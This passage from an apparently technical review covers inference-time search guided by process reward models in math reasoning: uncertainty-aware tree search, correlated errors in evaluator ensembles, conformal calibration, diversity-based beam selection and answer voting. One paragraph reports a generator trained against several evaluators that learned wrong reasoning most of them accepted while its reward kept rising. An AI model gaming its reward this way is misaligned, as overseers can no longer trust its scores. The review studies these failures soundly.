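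ReSCALE's results don't show that tree search is the best use of a large budget, because Ugadiarov and colleagues didn't test best-of-N with the same budget. On GSM8K, the large budget was 16,000 to 18,000 tokens per problem, while the best-of-32 baseline used about 3,500 and reached 53.4%.

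## When the uncertainty estimate is also wrong

Uncertainty-model search trains a second model to predict when a PRM's scores are unreliable, and explores more widely where that model predicts errors. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search*, presented at ICLR 2026 workshops, reports that the method did no better than ordinary beam search with some generators and worse with others.

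To learn where the PRM is unreliable, a second model needs examples of the PRM's errors. One way to find them is to compare the PRM's scores with the success rates of Monte Carlo continuations. If a prefix scores 0.85 but only 2 of its 16 continuations succeed, the score is about 0.73 too high. The second model can then learn to predict this gap from the prefix. The abstract doesn't say how the researchers labeled their examples.

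Uncertainty-model search generates more next steps from prefixes where the predicted uncertainty is high, in the hope that more exploration will resolve the doubt.

The uncertainty model did well on held-out data similar to its training data, but the search method that used it only matched beam search with instruction-tuned generators. With reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method consistently lowered performance as computation grew. The abstract gives no figures, so the size of the losses is unclear.

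The researchers suggest that search leads to prefixes unlike the training data, where both the PRM and the uncertainty model fail. But extra branching could do harm even with a perfect uncertainty model, because it means selecting from more candidates where the PRM's scores are least reliable.

Suppose every next step from a familiar prefix has a success probability of 0.70, and the noise in its score has a standard deviation of 0.05. For a doubtful prefix, these figures are 0.50 and 0.20. With four next steps from each, the highest score averages 0.75 for the familiar prefix and 0.71 for the doubtful one. With 16 next steps from the doubtful prefix, its highest score averages 0.85, so the program will usually prefer the worse prefix.

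### Selecting for underestimated uncertainty

A held-out test measures how well an uncertainty estimate works on typical prefixes, but a search picks unusual ones. A search that selects prefixes with high scores and low estimated uncertainty also selects those where both the score and the uncertainty estimate are wrong.

Suppose a verifier gives high scores to 10% of wrong prefixes, and the uncertainty estimate flags 90% of these errors. Then only 1% of wrong prefixes have both a high score and low reported uncertainty. The table shows the chance that several independent wrong candidates include at least one such prefix.

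| Wrong candidates | At least one scores high | At least one scores high with low uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 16 | 81% | 15% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% |
| 256 | Almost 100% | 92% |

The uncertainty estimate lets the program consider about ten times as many candidates at the same risk, but a large enough search will still find an error that the estimate does not flag. If the estimate flags only half of the errors on the prefixes that a search reaches, the risk with 16 candidates rises from 15% to 56%.

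The same effect appears when a program ranks candidates by a lower confidence bound. Let q be the true value and e the error in the score, so the score is q + e. Let σ be the correct uncertainty and u the amount by which the estimate understates it, so the reported uncertainty is σ − u. Then

lower bound = (q + e) − c(σ − u) = (q − cσ) + (e + cu)

Choosing the highest bound therefore favors candidates with a large e + cu. A larger c gives more protection when the reported uncertainty is accurate, but makes the choice more sensitive to errors in that estimate. With c = 2, understating the uncertainty by 0.10 raises the bound as much as overstating the score by 0.20.

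### What each rule does with a confident error

Suppose a wrong solution has a mean score of 0.85, and a correct one has a mean score of 0.66 and an uncertainty of 0.08. The wrong solution's estimated uncertainty is 0.30 if the estimate reflects the problem with that solution, and 0.03 if it doesn't. The table compares the two cases, using bounds one standard deviation from the mean.

| Rule | Wrong solution reported at 0.30 | Wrong solution reported at 0.03 |
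|---|---|---|
| Stop if the leader's lower bound is above the rival's upper bound | Continues (0.55 against 0.74) | Stops on the wrong solution (0.82 against 0.74) |
| Choose the highest lower bound | Correct solution (0.58 to 0.55) | Wrong solution (0.82 to 0.58) |
| Choose the highest upper bound | Wrong solution (1.15 to 0.74) | Wrong solution (0.88 to 0.74) |
| Thompson sampling with normal draws | Wrong solution 73% of the time | Wrong solution 99% of the time |

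The confidence-bound stopping test ends generation early, and the lower-bound rule switches to the wrong solution. The upper-bound rule chooses the wrong solution in both cases. When that solution's reported uncertainty is 0.03, the rule keeps choosing it unless the correct solution's uncertainty is above 0.22.

If these were prefixes, a confident error would also reduce the budget for continuations. For a 99% chance of a correct answer, six continuations are needed if the lower bound on the success probability is 0.55, but only three if it is 0.82. If the wrong prefix's true success probability is 0.10, three continuations have only a 27% chance of including a correct one. Dropout tree search would treat the wrong prefix as familiar and give it no extra PRM passes.

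A correct prefix is also unlikely to be extended if the reward model gives it a low score with low uncertainty. For example, none of the selection rules in the table would be likely to choose a prefix with a score of 0.30 and an uncertainty of 0.03.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

An ensemble can detect an error only if its members disagree about it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze a model in which each member's error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u. For J members with independent individual parts:

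variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Averaging reduces the individual errors but not the shared error, which doesn't appear in the disagreement. The table applies these formulas to ten members, each with an error standard deviation of 0.10, and gives both results as standard deviations. The last column shows how much, on average, the highest average score among 16 equally good candidates overestimates their true quality.

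| Correlation between members' errors | Error of the average score | Disagreement | Overestimate for the best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.095 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.074 | 0.067 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.030 | 0.17 |

As the correlation between the members' errors rises from 0 to 0.9, the ensemble's error triples while the disagreement among its members falls by two thirds. An ensemble with highly correlated errors therefore looks more certain even though it is less accurate.

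Afrin and Shihab also prove that the members' scores alone can't reveal the shared error. If every member overrates a wrong solution by 0.2, its scores are the same as those of a solution that really is 0.2 better. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside information or further assumptions about the errors.

Measurements show that language models make substantially correlated errors when they judge other models' outputs. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Two judges that differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

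*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between judges' errors, which made nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6 independent ones. These judges were separate models, while the heads of a last-layer ensemble share a network and its training data, so the heads' errors are probably more correlated.

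More variety among the members of an ensemble helps to some extent. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models outperformed single ones. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs generalized better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed. But some exploits still worked because all the members made similar errors.

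*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same problem when training a generator against several evaluators. Accuracy on GSM8K rose at first and then fell, while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The generator had learned patterns of wrong reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. This is a harder test of the ensemble than a single search, because training can adapt the generator to its evaluators over many updates, but a large search can also find errors that the evaluators share.

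### Why dropout tree search did better

Dropout passes share the errors of the single process reward model (PRM) they come from. Yet dropout tree search beat beam search by about six points on MATH-500, even with fixed settings, though the two methods differ in several ways.

| | Dropout tree search | Uncertainty-model search |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | Instruction-tuned, 0.5 to 8 billion parameters | Instruction-tuned models and reasoning models |
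| Source of the uncertainty | Variation between dropout passes of the PRM | A second trained model |
| Response to high uncertainty | More PRM passes for promising prefixes | More next steps |
| Budget | 4 to 256 candidates, with computation matched between methods | Not given in the abstract |
| Tuning | Dropout rate compared by search accuracy, controller trained on final answers | Model trained to predict when the PRM is unreliable |

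The generators can't be the only cause of the difference, because the results also differ on instruction-tuned models. On those models, dropout tree search improved on beam search, while uncertainty-model search only tied with beam search.

How the program responds to uncertainty may matter more than how accurate the uncertainty estimate is. Running the PRM more times makes the average score more precise before the program uses it, which helps even if the variance is a poor guide to errors. Generating more next steps doesn't make the PRM more reliable, and it gives the PRM more candidates to misrank. Dropout tree search also divides continuations among prefixes in proportion to their scores, so a lower-scoring prefix can still receive some.

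Tuning may also have helped. Song and colleagues tuned their method to reach correct answers, and the uncertainty model's accuracy on held-out prefixes is less directly related to that goal.

Song and colleagues didn't test dropout tree search on reasoning models, so it might fail there too. Testing it on the same reasoning models would show whether its advantage holds. Using the uncertainty model to assign extra PRM passes instead of extra branches would show whether the losses came from the estimate itself or from how it was used.

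### Conformal guarantees under changed settings

Some methods use a calibration sample to set a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen level. Conformal prediction is a general way to do this. For example, given a multiple-choice question, it can return a set of answers that should contain the correct one at least 90% of the time.

A common version records 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer on each calibration question. It then finds a threshold that about 90% of these values don't exceed. For a new question, it keeps every answer whose value is at or below the threshold. The guarantee requires the calibration values and the new value to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

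Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested the effect of changing the inference settings while keeping the model and questions the same. They combined three levels of numerical precision with four temperatures, which control how strongly a model favors its most likely outputs. They calibrated the threshold under each of the twelve combinations and ran eight models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. The table shows how often the prediction set contained the correct answer, averaged over the models, with a target of 90%.

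| Benchmark | Threshold from the same settings | Average over the other settings | Worst of the other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On a fourth benchmark, MobileActions, the average effect was only a few points. The loss also varied between models, so a small loss in one test doesn't show that a guarantee will hold elsewhere.

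Temperature alone can cause a threshold to exclude the correct answer. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.70 and the correct one 0.30 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, these probabilities become 0.84 and 0.16. A threshold that keeps answers with a probability of at least 0.25 therefore includes the correct answer at a temperature of 1 but not at 0.5.

Setting a separate threshold for each combination and using the most cautious one restored the target in nearly every case, but produced larger sets of answers. Pooling the calibration data from all the combinations worked less well, and the resulting sets contained the correct answer only 68.6% of the time on MMLU-Pro.

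These tests used multiple-choice and classification tasks, so their figures don't apply to search. But the conformal version of Park and colleagues' lower bound also requires new prefixes to resemble the calibration set. Changing the generator's temperature can change its success probabilities, and running the PRM at lower precision can change its scores. Either change is a reason to recalibrate, even without considering how search selects prefixes.

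### Relying less on the verifier

Yu and colleagues paired their test of random selection, in a beam search that keeps eight of 64 candidates, with a second way to rely less on the value model. It completes each prefix once, has the same value model score the finished solution, and combines the two scores:

combined score = λ × score of the finished solution + (1 − λ) × score of the prefix

The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the program kept at least one valid prefix. A higher temperature makes the random choice less dependent on the scores. The generator was DeepSeekMath 7B. In the last two columns, the training data excluded the difficulty level being tested.

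| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, not in training data | Level 5, not in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, temperature 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Random choice, temperature 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
| Random choice, temperature 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| One completion, λ = 0.5 | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| One completion, λ = 0.75 | +1.4 | −0.3 | +3.0 | +2.2 |
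| One completion, λ = 1 | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

Randomness helped more outside the training distribution, where the value model was presumably less reliable. Completing the prefixes worked best when the program ignored their original scores. The finished solutions were apparently easier to judge than the prefixes, but errors that the value model can't detect will remain. The method also uses far more computation, since 64 candidates at each of ten steps would require 640 completions.

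Yu and colleagues didn't report whether either method improved final answers, and their measure favors random choice. If six of the 64 candidate prefixes are valid, choosing eight at random keeps at least one valid prefix 57% of the time. But on average fewer than one of the eight is valid, so the program still has to find a correct solution among many wrong ones.

There is some evidence on final answers from Ugadiarov and colleagues, whose tree search was less accurate on GSM8K without its random term.

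A program can also keep a varied set of prefixes on purpose. Joo and Klabjan assume that a PRM makes similar errors on similar prefixes. Their method, maximin search, chooses the set with the highest value of

sum of scores − B × √(sum of similarities)

The second sum covers every ordered pair of prefixes in the set, including each prefix paired with itself. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1 and comes from the PRM's internal representation of the text. Under the paper's assumption, the penalty is the largest total error the PRM could make on the set, and B sets the scale of possible errors.

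Suppose the program can keep two of three prefixes. Two are near-copies, with scores of 0.85 and 0.84 and a similarity of 0.95. The third scores 0.78 and has a similarity of 0.20 to each of them. With B = 0.2, the near-copies have a value of 1.69 − 0.2 × √3.9 = 1.30, while the first and third have a value of 1.63 − 0.2 × √2.4 = 1.32. The program keeps the first and third, which are less likely to both be ruined by one shared mistake.

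Joo and Klabjan tested two generators on four benchmarks, with 16 and 64 solutions. Averaged over all 16 combinations, maximin search was 2.1 points more accurate than ordinary PRM-guided beam search and 1.4 points more accurate than best-of-N. The clearest gain over beam search was on MATH-500 with Phi-3.5-mini and 64 solutions, where maximin search scored 70.2% and beam search scored 66.4%. The selection added less than 0.3% to the running time with 16 solutions.

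The paper reports a 17% to 35% improvement over beam search, but the relative gains in its results table range from about 3% to 28%, depending on the generator and budget. The largest gains are on AIME, where beam search solved so few problems that solving one or two more made a large percentage difference.

In another test, Joo and Klabjan added independent random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 problems. With a noise standard deviation of 1, beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. The test shows that maximin search tolerates random errors, but it doesn't cover the shared errors that motivated the method. The similarity measure can also fail when a small difference matters. If the PRM treats "8 × 12 = 96" and "8 × 10 = 80" as almost the same, the penalty may cause the program to keep only one, possibly the wrong one.

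### Combining scores with votes

Agreement between solutions gives some information that doesn't come from the verifier. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, propose two ways to combine it with PRM scores:

- **Hybrid vote.** If at least half of the solutions give the same answer, the program returns that answer. Otherwise, it returns the answer of the solution with the highest score.
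- **Weighted vote.** For each answer, the program calculates the mean score and the number of solutions that reached it. It rescales both so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1, and returns the answer with the highest average of the two.

In both methods, a solution's score is the lowest of its step scores. Suppose seven solutions to the cookie problem give these results:

| Answer | Solutions | Mean score | Rescaled frequency | Rescaled score | Average |
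|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 |

Best-of-7 could return the wrong answer, 3, because of one confident error. Both combined methods return 6. Han and colleagues report that the two methods improved on majority voting and ordinary PRM selection with several PRMs, and that the weighted vote was generally more robust.

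The weighted vote can tie when there are only two distinct answers. The rescaled values are then all 0 or 1, so if one answer is more common and the other has a higher mean score, both average 0.50, however large the differences are. Neither method helps if the generator and the PRM make the same mistake.

### Retraining and abstaining

A search can produce the training examples that its verifier lacks. A program can collect the prefixes that the search selected, sample continuations from them, and retrain the PRM on the results. A wrong prefix that the PRM scored at 0.85 might get a label of 0.10. This targets the errors that affect the search's choices, but the new PRM will have different errors, so the process may need several rounds.

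Joo and Klabjan describe three related methods, ReST-MCTS*, V-STaR and PRIME, which update the verifier, the generator or both using newly generated solutions. They point out that these methods need more training and that some need known answers. They don't compare the methods with maximin search, so it is unclear which approach gives more accuracy for the same computation. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, finds a persistent gap between learned PRMs and perfect verifiers.

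The same kind of retraining could improve an uncertainty model. It would use the prefixes that search selects instead of ordinary held-out prefixes, because those are the ones on which the model needs to be accurate. The negative result for uncertainty-model search makes this a natural next experiment, but doesn't show that it would succeed.

Another option, which Park and colleagues suggest but don't test, is to return no answer when the estimated success probability is too low. The wrong answers most likely to be returned are then those with high estimated probabilities. Suppose 30 of a program's 100 answers are wrong, and it withholds 20 of the wrong answers and 10 of the correct ones. The share of wrong answers among those it returns falls from 30% to 14%. If search makes the uncertainty estimate less reliable, and the program withholds only 10 wrong answers along with the 10 correct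 ones, the share is 25%.

### Checks that don't use a learned model

Tests can reject a wrong program, and a proof checker can reject a wrong formal proof, no matter how highly the verifier scored it. These checks provide the outside information that Afrin and Shihab show an ensemble needs. A confident error by the verifier then wastes computation but doesn't have to become the final answer. Yu and colleagues note that with a perfect check, coverage equals accuracy, so generating more independent solutions can't make the result worse.

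Real checks can miss errors. A program may pass every available test and still fail on other inputs, and a larger search is more likely to find such a program. A proof checker can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but not that the formal statement matches the original question. In the cookie problem, checking the arithmetic would catch "8 × 10 = 96" but accept "4 × 12 = 48" and "48 ÷ 16 = 3", because the mistake there was reading a batch as one dozen.

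These checks also usually apply only to finished solutions. If a learned verifier guides the earlier steps, it can still drop every good prefix before a correct solution reaches the check. Sampling solutions independently avoids this risk, and keeping the beam varied reduces it.
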